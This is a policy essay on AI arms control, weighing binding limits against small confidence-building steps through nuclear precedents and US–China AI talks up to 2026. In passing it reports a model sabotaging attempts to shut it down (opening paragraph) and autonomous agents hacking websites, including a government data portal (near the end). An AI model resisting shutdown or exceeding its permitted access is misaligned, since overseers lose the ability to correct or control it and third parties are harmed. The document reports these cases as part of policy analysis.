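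Dodge and Hochberg barely consider the last question, although their article raises it. They describe experiments in which a model sabotaged attempts to shut it down, and conclude that finding a way to control the spread of such systems is incredibly important. Export controls might keep those systems from adversaries, but they would not help if an American laboratory lost control of its own, which a policy of maximum speed could make more likely. People who fear that outcome place a high value on *B*, the benefit of mutual restraint, and may reasonably accept more uncertainty in a treaty than Dodge and Hochberg would.

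In the United States, the president does not decide alone whether the risk is worth taking. Kennedy told Khrushchev that inspections mattered to Congress as well as to him. Treaties need a two-thirds vote in the Senate, so 34 senators who will tolerate less risk than the president can block a treaty he considers safe enough.

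## Should negotiators begin with a binding limit or with smaller steps?

Many people with experience of arms control would start with measures such as a hotline, a code of conduct or a meeting of scientists, and leave binding limits on AI until later. This is partly because these measures don't need a vote in the US Senate, where 34 senators can block a treaty. Critics answer that AI is advancing too fast for this approach.

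### The order that Kissinger and Allison proposed

Kissinger and Allison's *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023) sets out the most complete sequence, based on the history of nuclear weapons. In 1945 Henry Stimson, the US secretary of war, proposed sharing the atomic monopoly with the Soviet Union and Britain. Dean Acheson, at the State Department, turned the idea into a plan for an international authority that alone would possess atomic weapons. The Soviet Union rejected the plan in 1946 and had its own bomb three years later. At their peak the American and Soviet arsenals held more than 60,000 weapons.

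Restraint came later and in pieces, where the rivals found what Kissinger and Allison call "islands of shared interests". Neither wanted other countries to get the bomb. They agreed informally not to interfere with each other's surveillance, and they banned tests in the atmosphere to protect their own citizens from fallout. They took some of these steps while each was still seeking superiority.

Kissinger and Allison concluded that the boldest AI proposals repeat the failures of the 1940s. They named Elon Musk's demand for a six-month pause, the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal to abolish AI, and the psychologist Gary Marcus's call for a global governmental body. They wrote that all three would require leading states to subordinate their sovereignty, and that no great power has ever forgone a technology that a competitor might use to threaten its survival.

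A temporary pause in AI development needs no world authority, and it has a nuclear precedent. Gottemoeller recounts in *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control Negotiations* that Kennedy announced in June 1963 that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as others did not, and that the test ban was signed two months later. The harder objection is that a pause would be difficult to verify. Kennedy would have known of any Soviet test in the atmosphere, but an AI laboratory cannot be as sure that its rivals have stopped.

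Kissinger and Allison also listed three ways in which AI differs from nuclear weapons. Companies lead its development, it is digital and so hard to count, and it advances at a speed that makes lengthy negotiations "impossible". They wanted restraints in place before machines began to set their own objectives, which some experts then expected within five years. They advised these steps:

1. Each company that trains advanced models sets up a group to study the human and geopolitical effects of its work.
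2. The president and Congress appoint a national commission of former leaders from business, Congress, the armed forces and intelligence. It proposes mandatory safeguards, including tests for extreme risks before a company releases a model.
3. Biden and Xi talk privately about AI arms control, if possible that November. Each explains how he sees the risks and what his country is doing to prevent catastrophic uses.
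4. American and Chinese scientists form an advisory group on the pattern of Track II talks, to prepare the leaders' next discussion.
5. Governments with advanced AI programmes open formal negotiations on an international framework and an agency comparable to the IAEA.

Some of these steps could overlap, since Kissinger and Allison thought it was not too early to talk to China while Washington was still writing its own rules. But the fifth step is the kind of lengthy negotiation they had just called impossible. They gave no date for it and suggested no temporary limit for the years before it finished.

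Kissinger's own career offers some support for the second step. A State Department volume of documents on SALT I, the first talks on limiting missiles, covers nine months of preparation in Washington. During that time the White House set up a Verification Panel, chaired by Kissinger, to work out whether the United States could monitor Soviet forces under an agreement. The panel later became the main forum for the technical side of the talks. Serious national preparation can therefore take less than a year, at least when the government already employs people who understand the weapons.

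Allison (2024) returned to the subject in *The National Insecurity of AI*, after a workshop of former officials and business leaders. His biography lists senior Pentagon posts but no treaty negotiation. Many American strategists thought it pointless to discuss AI risks with China. Allison still disagreed, citing the electronic locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. He argued that once the United States had these locks, it was better off if the Soviet Union had them too.

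In other respects he had become less confident. In 2023 he and Kissinger had written that leaders understood enough to begin making hard choices, but in 2024 he wrote that no one knew how likely the worst risks were or what to do about them. He also expected that, without a catastrophe, Washington would be no more successful at limiting AI over the next decade than it had been at limiting social media. If he was right, the sequence would stall at its second step, because a government that cannot restrain its own companies has nothing to offer a foreign government. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for oversight in 2026, which makes his comparison with social media less convincing, though companies that ask for rules may still oppose the rules they are given.

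### Gottemoeller and Jenkins on preparing talks

Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, told Laurel Baker (2024) in an interview for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that she would "take it stepwise" in resuming arms control with Russia. She would start with a moratorium on intermediate-range missiles in Europe, because Putin had offered one, with verification, in 2020. New START's limits would stay in place in the meantime. She would settle which constraints mattered before deciding whether to put them in a treaty or in an executive agreement, which a president can conclude without the two-thirds Senate vote that a treaty needs.

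Her first step is therefore itself a limit. It covers one class of missile, the other side has already proposed it, and inspectors could check it. People who cite negotiators in favour of small steps often mean something softer, such as a dialogue or a statement of principles.

In December 2025, two months before New START expired, Gottemoeller (2025) described in *Testimony before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee on an "Arms Race 2.0"* how she would prepare for a summit with China. Government experts would first agree on what they could realistically put to both presidents. She thought President Trump would want more than the start of a dialogue, so she suggested several concrete measures. China could agree to ban weapons that travel partly in orbit before striking, for example, or not to undermine New START's limits. The two countries could also set up a centre for routine messages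 about nuclear risks, like the one Washington and Moscow have. She wanted the United States to modernise its forces while talks proceeded, because she does not believe in diplomacy for its own sake.

None of this testimony concerns AI, but two of her remarks in the 2024 interview do. She saw no disagreement among the five recognised nuclear powers that a human must make the decision to launch, and she worried that Washington and Beijing might come to think differently about what AI implies. That worry is a reason to talk to China, but she did not say whether talks on AI should start with a limit.

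An episode in Gottemoeller's history of nuclear negotiations suggests that a limit may look like a trick if it is proposed before both sides understand its purpose. At Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967, President Johnson's delegation told the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that both countries should limit missile defences, because if one side could stop most incoming missiles, the other could no longer count on being able to retaliate. The Soviet leaders were baffled that anyone could object to defending a country. Gottemoeller explains that the Soviet military kept nuclear doctrine to itself, so the party leadership had probably never heard the idea in any detail. Five years later, Brezhnev signed a treaty based on that idea.

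Bonnie Jenkins addressed AI directly in 2023, as under secretary for arms control. In *Revitalizing Arms Control*, she wrote that states that agree on rules for a new technology too quickly may get "locked in" to an approach that fails to anticipate how armed forces will use it, while states that wait too long may lose the chance to shape it. She proposed counting non-binding commitments, codes of conduct, hotlines and exchanges of information as arms control, and starting on them while the technology was still developing. She presented these as an addition to verified treaties, which she called excellent tools for managing nuclear risks.

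Jenkins's best example was the United States' promise in April 2022 not to test missiles that destroy satellites. That December, 155 countries voted for a UN resolution supporting the pledge. Nine voted against, including Russia and China, the two rivals whose restraint mattered most to Washington. She also cited the declaration on military AI that her department had launched in February 2023, whose principles cover matters such as training the personnel who use AI systems. Jenkins was defending her own department's policy on military uses of AI, which is a different undertaking from capping the training of commercial models.

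### Managing the competition

Some analysts go further and would leave AI development unrestricted. In *Recalibrating Arms Control for Emerging Technologies*, Anna Péczeli (2024) argues that states should restrict only the most destabilising uses of new technologies. Péczeli, a researcher at the Livermore laboratory, where Albertson also works, writes as a scholar. She says informal commitments are faster to negotiate, cheaper and easier to adapt, but they usually lack verification, governments can easily drop them, and an injured party has few legal remedies. She thinks formal agreements on AI are mostly impractical because AI has both civilian and military uses, good ways to check compliance are lacking, and governments don't want such agreements.

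Péczeli's main proposal related to AI is a promise not to attack the computer systems that control another state's nuclear weapons. She admits it would be hard to verify and relies on the threat of retaliation in kind to enforce it.

Péczeli also draws lessons from the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22, where the leading naval powers began with a binding limit on their largest warships despite poor relations. Budgets had already forced the United States, Britain and Japan to cut their building programmes, so the agreement largely confirmed decisions they had made. She infers that the easiest agreements cover things states have already decided not to do. After the agreement, competition shifted to smaller ships. If a compute cap had the same side effect, laboratories would put more effort into better algorithms, which inspectors cannot count.

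The analysts Megan Lamberth and Paul Scharre share Péczeli's preference for starting small. In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, they argue that one successful agreement makes the next more likely in the long run. For example, the ban on landmines probably made the ban on cluster munitions possible. They recommend beginning with "low-hanging fruit", such as rules for how unmanned ships behave near other vessels. To show how much patience even modest results require, they count more than 15 meetings on arms control among the leading military powers between 1868 and 1938.

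Lamberth and Scharre support some limits on development. They call shaping the technology to make it more controllable the most important thing Washington can do, and their plan would restrict China's production of advanced chips and keep its companies dependent on American chips. China would have no say in these measures. This fits awkwardly with the unmanned-ships agreement, which is meant to build trust with a government whose chip industry the same plan would hold back.

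### How long earlier steps took

The record of earlier steps depends a good deal on when one starts the clock.

| Step | Start | End | Time | Relation to limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech, December 1953 | Statute took effect, July 1957 | 3 years 7 months | Before: the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968 |
| Hotline | American and Soviet drafts, early 1962 | Signature, 20 June 1963 | Just over a year | Weeks before the partial test ban, nine years before limits on missiles |
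| SALT I | First session, 17 November 1969 | Signature, May 1972 | 2 years 6 months | Itself a limit |
| Incidents at Sea agreement | American proposal, March 1968 | Signature, 25 May 1972 | 4 years 2 months | Alongside SALT I |
| New START | Presidents agreed to negotiate, April 2009 | Signature, April 2010; in force February 2011 | 1 year, plus 10 months for ratification | Itself a limit, replacing an earlier one |

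The hotline took eight months counting from the Cuban missile crisis, but longer counting from 1954, when, according to the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Hot Line Agreement Entered Into Force*, Moscow proposed safeguards against surprise attack. New START was quick because its negotiators could build on the inspections and definitions in START, which had taken nine years to negotiate.

The Incidents at Sea agreement, in which the American and Soviet navies promised to keep their warships a safe distance apart and stop harassing each other, took four years to reach, most of them spent waiting. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Moscow did not accept the American proposal until November 1970. The negotiations took only two nine-day sessions. According to *Incidents-At-Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, an encyclopedia article, they went quickly because naval staffs handled them as a practical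 matter and kept them away from political attention. Two serious collisions, in April 1970 and October 1971, had shown both navies why they needed an agreement.

Binding limits do not always take longer than softer measures. In the table, New START took less time than the IAEA or the Incidents at Sea agreement. A binding limit does not always need a treaty, either. The part of SALT I that froze missile launchers was an executive agreement, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*. The longest delay was usually the wait until both governments wanted to talk.

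### The case for a limit first

People who want a limit first, such as the signatories of the 2023 open letter calling for a pause, reply that AI will advance too quickly for the step-by-step approach used with nuclear weapons. The 1987 treaty that first abolished a class of nuclear missiles came 24 years after the US-Soviet hotline. SALT I was faster, but even a negotiation of that length would take up a substantial part of the history of modern AI.

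METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, measures progress by how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated this length at about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, the leading model when Kissinger and Allison wrote. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), it estimated 16 hours or more for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which it had tested in March. The length had increased at least 270 times in 29 months, one month less than SALT I took to negotiate. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that the length doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, it would grow eightfold during a negotiation as short as New START's. METR warns that its estimates above 16 hours are unreliable, and its tasks do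 not cover everything people do. But the gap between the pace of AI progress and the pace of negotiation is too large to depend on these limitations.

The nuclear record also shows that delay can be harmful. In July 1968 President Johnson announced missile negotiations with the Soviet Union, but the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia the next month delayed the talks until November 1969. That year, according to the encyclopedia article *SALT Treaties*, the United States successfully tested missiles that carry several warheads, each aimed at its own target, five years ahead of the Soviet Union. SALT I did not restrict these weapons, and the number of warheads kept growing. Gottemoeller considers them the real reason both sides turned to reductions in the 1980s. START, which halved deployed warheads to 6,000 on each side, did not enter into force until 1994.

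The article assumes that timely negotiations would have stopped those missiles. That is doubtful, because the United States was ahead and had an obvious reason to keep its advantage. The side leading in AI would face the same temptation. An earlier start would at least have let negotiators discuss the missiles before they existed, and Lamberth and Scharre agree that states find it easier to ban weapons their armed forces do not yet rely on, such as nuclear weapons in space and blinding lasers.

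But speed also makes a limit harder to write. Before the First World War, governments outlawed poison gas only when it came from projectiles, so the ban did not cover the chlorine that Germany released from canisters at Ypres in its first large-scale gas attack. A compute cap could become outdated in a similar way. Lamberth and Scharre report that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in image recognition halved every nine months between 2012 and 2021. If that rate applied to a cap and negotiations took as long as SALT I, the threshold would allow ten times as much capability, measured this way, at signing as when it was first discussed. To keep up with new technology, New START let either party raise a new kind of strategic weapon in the treaty's commission, though the other party did not have to accept limits on it.

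A strictly verified cap can't come first because on-chip meters are still years away. An early limit would have to be either a looser cap that each side checks partly through its own intelligence gathering, or a narrower rule about something visible, such as declaring every large data centre. The Soviet Union and the United States accepted a crude freeze in 1972, but they could count each other's silos from space.

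### Did small steps lead to limits, or replace them?

When the White House (1963) announced the hotline, it called the agreement "a limited but practical step" and hoped that wider ones would follow. The test ban followed within weeks, but both agreements came out of the missile crisis, which had frightened the leaders on both sides, so the hotline may not have led to the test ban. The hotline is also not a clear case of starting small, because the idea of a direct link had appeared in the American and Soviet drafts of 1962 for general and complete disarmament. Those plans failed, and the link is one of the few parts that anyone carried out.

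The hotline between Washington and Moscow made accidental war less likely without removing any missiles. During the 1967 Arab–Israeli war, the United States sent messages over it to prevent a misunderstanding about its fleet in the Mediterranean, according to the commentary published with the *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Direct Communications Link* (1963). The two sides used it again in 1973 and agreed to modernise it in 1971, 1984 and 1988.

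Measures of this kind also tend to last longer than limits. The Incidents at Sea agreement was signed at the same Moscow summit as SALT I and, according to the U.S. Naval Institute, was still in place with Russia decades later. By then the freeze on launchers had expired and the United States had left the treaty on missile defences. A navy loses little by keeping its distance from another navy's ships, so neither side had much reason to leave. Because such agreements require so little, they also do little to restrain an arms race.

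The United States and China have agreed on small steps but have never concluded a bilateral limit on their weapons. In 1998 they signed an agreement to consult on safety at sea, and several similar understandings followed. After a later confrontation over an American surveillance ship, the Federation of American Scientists called the 1998 agreement "evidently inadequate". In 2023 Jenkins complained that Beijing refused to join even measures meant to reduce the risk of accidental nuclear war. The November 2024 statement on human control of nuclear launches fits Péczeli's description of an easy agreement because, according to Gottemoeller, no nuclear power disagreed with the principle.

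Blaming the small steps for this would be unfair. China had far fewer nuclear weapons than the United States and saw openness about them as exposing its weaknesses, so it had little interest in a limit. The Soviet Union bargained from near parity with the United States. China and the United States are closer in AI than they were in nuclear weapons, which might make a limit easier to agree on, unless either expects to pull ahead.

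The Soviet case also suggests that negotiators need not choose between the two approaches. In 1971 a special working group of the SALT delegations negotiated the first modernisation of the hotline, according to the commentary on the *Agreement to Expand the U.S.-USSR Direct Communications Link* (1984). Their colleagues were negotiating over missiles at the same time, and the smaller agreement took no time away from the larger one. American and Chinese officials could likewise negotiate rules for reporting AI accidents while another group worked on a register of chips. But the SALT delegations were meeting because their governments had already agreed to negotiate limits.

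## What have the US–China talks on AI achieved, according to people who took part?

Washington and Beijing have made no comparable agreement to negotiate limits on AI. The two governments have acknowledged two formal meetings on the subject, in Geneva in May 2024 and in New York in September 2026, and planned another for late November 2026. They have put one specific principle in writing, that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Unofficial talks began years earlier and went into much more detail.

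### Seven years of unofficial talks

The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy have run a Track II dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. Two American participants, Ryan Hass and R. David Edelman, discussed it at a UN conference on AI and security, in a conversation Brookings published as *From Geneva* (2026). Hass was director for China at the National Security Council from 2013 to 2017. Edelman, also a former US official, spent years in a UN group of governmental experts on cybersecurity.

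Edelman said the two governments do not trust each other on AI or much else, but mutual interest keeps them talking. Both worry that terrorists or criminals could use AI to develop biological weapons or attack computer networks, and both fear an unintended war. He thinks unofficial talks are useful because officials have no time for 100-hour discussions or 50-page studies, and because a government can disown any idea the talks produce. Hass added that some meetings seem to achieve nothing, and then a later one is suddenly productive.

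Both men have reason to defend a project they have worked on for so long. Their point about trust is more persuasive than their praise of Track II, because claiming that seven years of meetings had built trust would have been more flattering.

DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (May 2024) gives another American account of talks, whose organisers it does not name. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, joined them in about 2020. He said the two sides had been talking past each other about lethal autonomous weapons because the Chinese participants defined them differently. Neither side understood the difference until both wrote their definitions down. Ordinary words also caused trouble, since the Chinese might say "platform" where the Americans said "system".

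A former senior US official in the same group, who spoke anonymously, described a role-play set in two invented countries, Green-Land and Blue-Land. A weapon from one country hits an aircraft from the other and kills the pilot, and the first country explains that its algorithm made a mistake. The participants quickly realized that nobody would believe this in a relationship as tense as the one between the United States and China, unless the first country had already done extensive work on safety standards and transparency.

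According to the former official, the exercise convinced the Chinese side that statements of principle were not enough. The group then drafted standards for investigating accidents. Neither military would admit the other's investigators, so the standards had to give each side another reason to believe that the other would find the cause of an accident and keep the weapon out of service until it was fixed. Some exchanges were unpleasant. A Chinese official once proposed a "75% safety level", and when the Americans asked about the remaining 25 per cent, he suggested that it might mean one dead American. The former official was not sure whether this was a joke.

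The same former official credited Track II talks with getting AI onto the list of seven outcomes from the meeting between Biden and Xi in November 2023, saying that officials needed someone to make them comfortable with such a complicated subject. This is plausible, since the American participants met Pentagon officials before they left for Thailand and planned to meet them again afterwards. But the former official has a stake in the talks, and DefenseScoop quotes nobody in either government who confirms the claim.

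### Geneva and the nuclear statement

The official talks Biden and Xi had agreed on took place in Geneva a few days before the Thailand meeting. Tarun Chhabra and Seth Center led the American delegation, and Yang Tao of the foreign ministry led the Chinese one. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, explains in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026) that the delegations expected different conversations. The Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks in detail, while the Chinese brought foreign-policy specialists who wanted Washington to lift its export controls.

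Hass was harsher, calling the Geneva meeting "shambolic" and diplomatically unprepared. He had left government seven years earlier, so his verdict is presumably second-hand. He wants both sides to agree on an agenda before the next meeting, and Gottemoeller would prepare a summit with China in much the same way.

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, is the most senior American to have judged the talks in print. In a January 2026 column for Mint, an Indian newspaper, he conceded that Geneva produced no significant results. He still considered it an important step because it was the first meeting of its kind and the two sides identified critical areas of risk that needed more work. Sullivan was defending his own administration's policy. None of the three men claims to have attended the meeting, but they agree that it settled nothing, and Singer and Hass give nearly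 the same reason.

Sullivan writes in his column that the November 2024 statement on nuclear weapons took more than a year to negotiate. The principle was easy to accept, but in his experience Chinese officials distrust any American proposal to reduce risk. Russia had also opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, so by agreeing to it with the United States, China would visibly depart from Russia's position.

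This complicates the view, based on Gottemoeller's remark, that the statement was an easy agreement. A government can accept a principle and still suffer diplomatically for saying so alongside a rival. Sullivan's account suggests that the delay was mainly political, so it is weak evidence of how long negotiators would need to draft a technical limit.

If the negotiations over the nuclear statement took more than a year, as his dates indicate, they began at least six months before the Geneva meeting. The meeting may have helped, but it cannot have been the statement's origin, although *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, from the newsletter AI Safety in China, credits it with producing the statement.

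The statement did not define human control or provide any way to check it. Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute called the statement an important point of convergence, but noted that both countries showed signs of integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems. Such integration is compatible with human control over the decision to launch, because a person can make that decision using warnings and options that software has prepared.

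Sullivan does not think arms control can be copied directly for AI. Like Afina, Lewis and Stewart, he points out that AI is general-purpose and built by private companies, and his doubts about verification are close to those of Ford, who served Republican presidents. He adds that dangers can come from terrorists or from the AI systems themselves. Nuclear negotiators also knew roughly what a new weapon would do, whereas AI experts disagree about whether to expect decades of gradual adoption or a superintelligence within a few years. Sullivan concludes that the US and Chinese governments should start direct talks immediately, even if the talks are modest, because AI will advance faster than diplomacy.

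### The official talks of 2026

Official US–China discussions of AI risk stopped after Geneva, and Trump and Xi agreed to resume them when they met in Beijing in mid-May 2026. AI Safety in China reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that talks could begin within four to eight weeks. They began about four months later, in September, when Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. Later that week Trump received Xi at the White House, and the two governments announced a standing dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen on 19 November.

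The American and Chinese accounts of these meetings are compatible on most points, but they emphasise different things.

| Occasion in 2026 | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| May, Beijing summit | Talks on "AI protocols", to keep powerful models away from non-state actors | A "constructive exchange" and a dialogue between governments, with no agenda or date |
| September, New York | A proposal that each side notify the other of AI incidents affecting national security | The first AI dialogue under the existing trade consultations |
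| September, White House summit | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue", an incident channel, and another exchange by November | An "AI Dialogue", an incident channel, another exchange in November, and a statement that AI must stay under human control |
| November, Shenzhen summit | Humans always involved in military decisions; no AI autonomy for major military actions | Joint work to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control |

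Trump's administration calls AI "super intelligence", and The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that the White House claimed the leaders had agreed to adopt this wording. The Chinese foreign ministry continued to call it AI. The two governments' failure to publish the same name for their dialogue is minor, but it suggests that drafting a definition of an AI incident will take some effort.

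The choice of officials could matter more. Technology and foreign-policy officials ran the Geneva talks, but in 2026 both governments assigned them to officials who handle trade. China's commerce ministry described the New York session as the first AI dialogue held under the trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). On 8 October a reporter asked the foreign ministry when the new dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, told him to ask the responsible department, as 华尔街见闻's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？* reports. Yet AI is formally part of the work of the foreign ministry's arms control department, alongside nuclear weapons and missiles.

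This arrangement lets Bessent and He take a proposal straight to their presidents, but it also means that AI risk is discussed alongside tariffs and chips. Singer blames the failure in Geneva partly on China's wish to discuss export controls, and he urges Washington to reject any deal that relaxes those controls in exchange for Chinese safety commitments. Such an exchange would be a natural proposal for Beijing to make in trade talks.

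*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent, in a speech in New York on 10 November, said he expected the two sides to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release and saw the dialogue as a way to prevent misunderstandings. In May, Singer had proposed starting with tests. He suggested that the two sides compare how they organise red-teaming, without revealing their prompts or specialist knowledge in fields such as biology.

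Bessent made the most ambitious claim after the Shenzhen summit, telling CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) also gives the version from Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. This version is much vaguer and does not mention armed forces. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the meeting included the agreement Bessent described.

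His two phrases also describe different rules. A missile defence system that fires automatically would break a rule that humans must be involved in every military decision, but it might be allowed under a rule about major actions. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has publicly explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it.

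It is unclear whether the exchange due by November took place. Taiwan's United Daily News (聯合新聞網) reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that both sides had confirmed a meeting for 27 November and were preparing it through the trade mechanism, partly online. As of 4 December, neither government appears to have published an account of it. Trump and Xi had discussed AI at a summit in Shenzhen, but Bessent had promised a discussion of testing methods between experts.

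### What Chinese participants want

Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, is China's best-known advocate of these talks. At the Munich Security Conference in February 2026, she urged cooperation on catastrophic risks. Several Chinese specialists published more detailed views around the May summit. AI Safety in China summarised them and cautioned that they do not represent official policy.

Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Tsinghua centre, who spoke alongside Edelman in Geneva, called a sweeping cooperation framework unrealistic. She preferred narrow areas in which both countries clearly face the same risk. She suggested that the two sides compare methods for evaluating AI safety, rehearse accidents jointly or in parallel, agree on terminology, and set up a way to communicate about incidents. She also criticised talk of an "AI race", which in her view increases mistrust and weakens the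 incentive to be careful. An American proposal could have included the same suggestions. Four months later the two governments agreed on an incident channel, and Bessent's November plan included the exchange on evaluation that she had suggested.

Sun Chenghao, who works at the same centre, proposed that Britain, France and Russia join the nuclear statement and that the UN take up its principle. He also proposed that the United States and China meanwhile develop more detailed ways of assessing and controlling the risks. He thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic, so the two countries would have to agree on specific red lines. Sullivan's account suggests that adding Russia would be harder than this bilateral work, because Russia had resisted similar wording before.

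Cai Cuihong of Fudan University said China would exchange incident reports and test methods on equal terms but would not submit to compliance rules that the United States had written alone. She warned against using AI security as a reason to restrict open-source models, cloud services or scientific exchange. Bessent's aim of keeping powerful models away from non-state actors could conflict with this position, because Chinese companies publish many of the best open models. A rule against releasing such models might look like basic non-proliferation to an American official but like an attempt to cripple China's most successful products to a Chinese one.

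Cai also said that AI governance must not become a closed club of a few technological powers. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun took a similar position in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), calling the UN the main channel for governing AI and the dialogue with Washington one of several useful ones. Edelman would put the bilateral talks first. He heard people at the Geneva conference ask for an IAEA for AI and thought the idea was very clear, but he expects international organisations to struggle even more than national governments to keep up with the technology. He also pointed out that intergovernmental bodies usually exclude the companies that develop AI.

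Xiao, Sun and Cai all work in institutions with a stake in continued dialogue, as do Hass and Edelman. Participants on both sides agree that only small, specific steps are realistic, but people who thought the talks pointless would seldom join them. The participants' agreement shows what might be negotiable between two governments that already want to talk.

### A red line around nuclear systems

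The most specific proposals to come out of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue appeared in September 2026, days before Xi's visit to Washington. Two participants, Melanie Sisson, a senior fellow at Brookings, and Tianjiao Jiang, an associate professor at Fudan University, each published recommendations. *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes the situation they had in mind, in which an AI system interferes with a nuclear command network or launches a military cyber operation and the other government has minutes to decide whether this is an attack.

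Sisson proposes that only humans should have the authority to launch AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Her rule would still allow such attacks if a human ordered them. It addresses the danger that an AI system malfunctions, exceeds its instructions or falls under someone else's control, and the victim cannot tell whether the attack was ordered or accidental.

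Jiang wants the two countries to go further and set explicit red lines that would stop AI from deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems, with further protection for infrastructure such as energy, finance and healthcare. He also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries cannot use the same phrase to justify different degrees of machine autonomy. Bessent's account of the Shenzhen understanding leaves this gap open, and Shanahan's group had the same difficulty with autonomous weapons.

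Nobody outside a military network could easily check whether its operators were following either set of rules. A country whose power grid had failed would still not know whether a person or a program had given the command. Commanders and engineers on each side would at least know from the red lines what to build into their own systems. A government that had promised human control would also have to explain any breach as either a violation or a loss of control.

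Jiang's third proposal is a military hotline for AI incidents. In his example, one country's defensive AI responds automatically to suspicious activity, and the other country mistakes the response for an attack and retaliates before it understands what happened. Over a hotline, the first government could say that the operation was accidental or unauthorised, or that it was still investigating.

Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University doubts that a hotline would work with China. When an American aircraft shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, Chinese officials refused calls from their American counterparts. Freeman explains that low-ranking officers have no authority to respond until the top leadership has settled on a position, which may take days or longer. Jiang's scenario allows only minutes, so a hotline could be useful only if Beijing authorised its staff to send some messages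 without asking first, for example that an operation was under investigation.

When Reuters published its report, neither government had publicly endorsed the proposals. The incident channel that Trump and Xi announced shortly afterwards resembles Jiang's hotline, but it came out of the trade talks, and Jiang had asked for a line between the two militaries. Stephen Wu, an investment manager, asked in comments to the news agency AFP how the text would define an incident and who would be at each end of the channel. A stolen model, a market crash and an intrusion by a runaway agent would each need different people to respond. Intrusion by an agent is already a practical concern, because OpenAI acknowledged in 2026 that its autonomous agents had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal.

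### Lonergan's standard

Judged against the goal of an arms-control agreement, the talks have achieved little, but Lonergan (2026) argues for a different standard in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* Erica Lonergan is a political scientist who studies cyber conflict and has worked on the staff of the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which advised Congress on cyber policy. Her article appeared on 6 November, while the two governments were preparing their next exchange.

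Lonergan points out that the dialogue and the incident channel would not restrain either country's AI development or change the balance of power, and that they come with no verification or enforcement. She therefore judges them as confidence-building measures, which succeed if they make each side's actions clearer to the other and reduce the chance of accidental escalation. She thinks both countries have a reason to want this. Each sees AI as a source of military advantage but also worries about how it could affect decisions on nuclear weapons. China acknowledged the risk of miscalculation and escalation in a 2021 official position paper.

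Her standard is fairer than treating the dialogue as a failed treaty, but the dialogue has not yet met it. The two governments have promised to share more information, but have published very little that either learned from the other. The record of the 1998 agreement on safety at sea is also mixed. China and the United States held no meetings under it from August 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, until April 2024. According to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*, they have met twice a year since then, most recently in Shanghai during the Shenzhen summit.

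The channel was therefore unavailable for twenty months, including during the balloon incident. If an AI channel followed the same pattern, it would work in calm periods and fail in the crisis it was built for. Observers could judge the new channel before any crisis by whether both sides test it regularly and keep answering during unrelated disputes.

### Did trust come first?

Mayhew and colleagues argued that governments should negotiate first instead of waiting for trust, and the 2024 nuclear statement partly supports this. Sullivan describes deep Chinese suspicion of American motives, but a shared fear was enough for the two sides to reach an agreement. Edelman gives the same explanation for seven years of Track II talks.

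But neither government had to disclose anything or give up a weapon it wanted under these agreements. In the inequality for deciding whether to sign a treaty, the loss from being cheated was therefore close to zero. Even someone as sure as Dodge and Hochberg that China would cheat could have accepted the nuclear statement at almost no risk. A compute cap would require each side to give up something valuable and admit inspectors, so the success of the statement is little evidence of whether two distrustful governments could agree to one.

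There is also little sign that the agreement built trust. After November 2024 the two governments held no formal talks on AI risk until September 2026. The change of American administration explains part of the delay, but an agreement that had built much confidence would probably have led to follow-up meetings sooner. Laboratory work, rather than diplomacy, made the conversation easier by giving the two sides more of the same evidence. Singer observes that Chinese institutions had started to take extreme risks seriously, and that Shanghai AI Lab had run its own evaluations, with results that Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark found similar to his company's.

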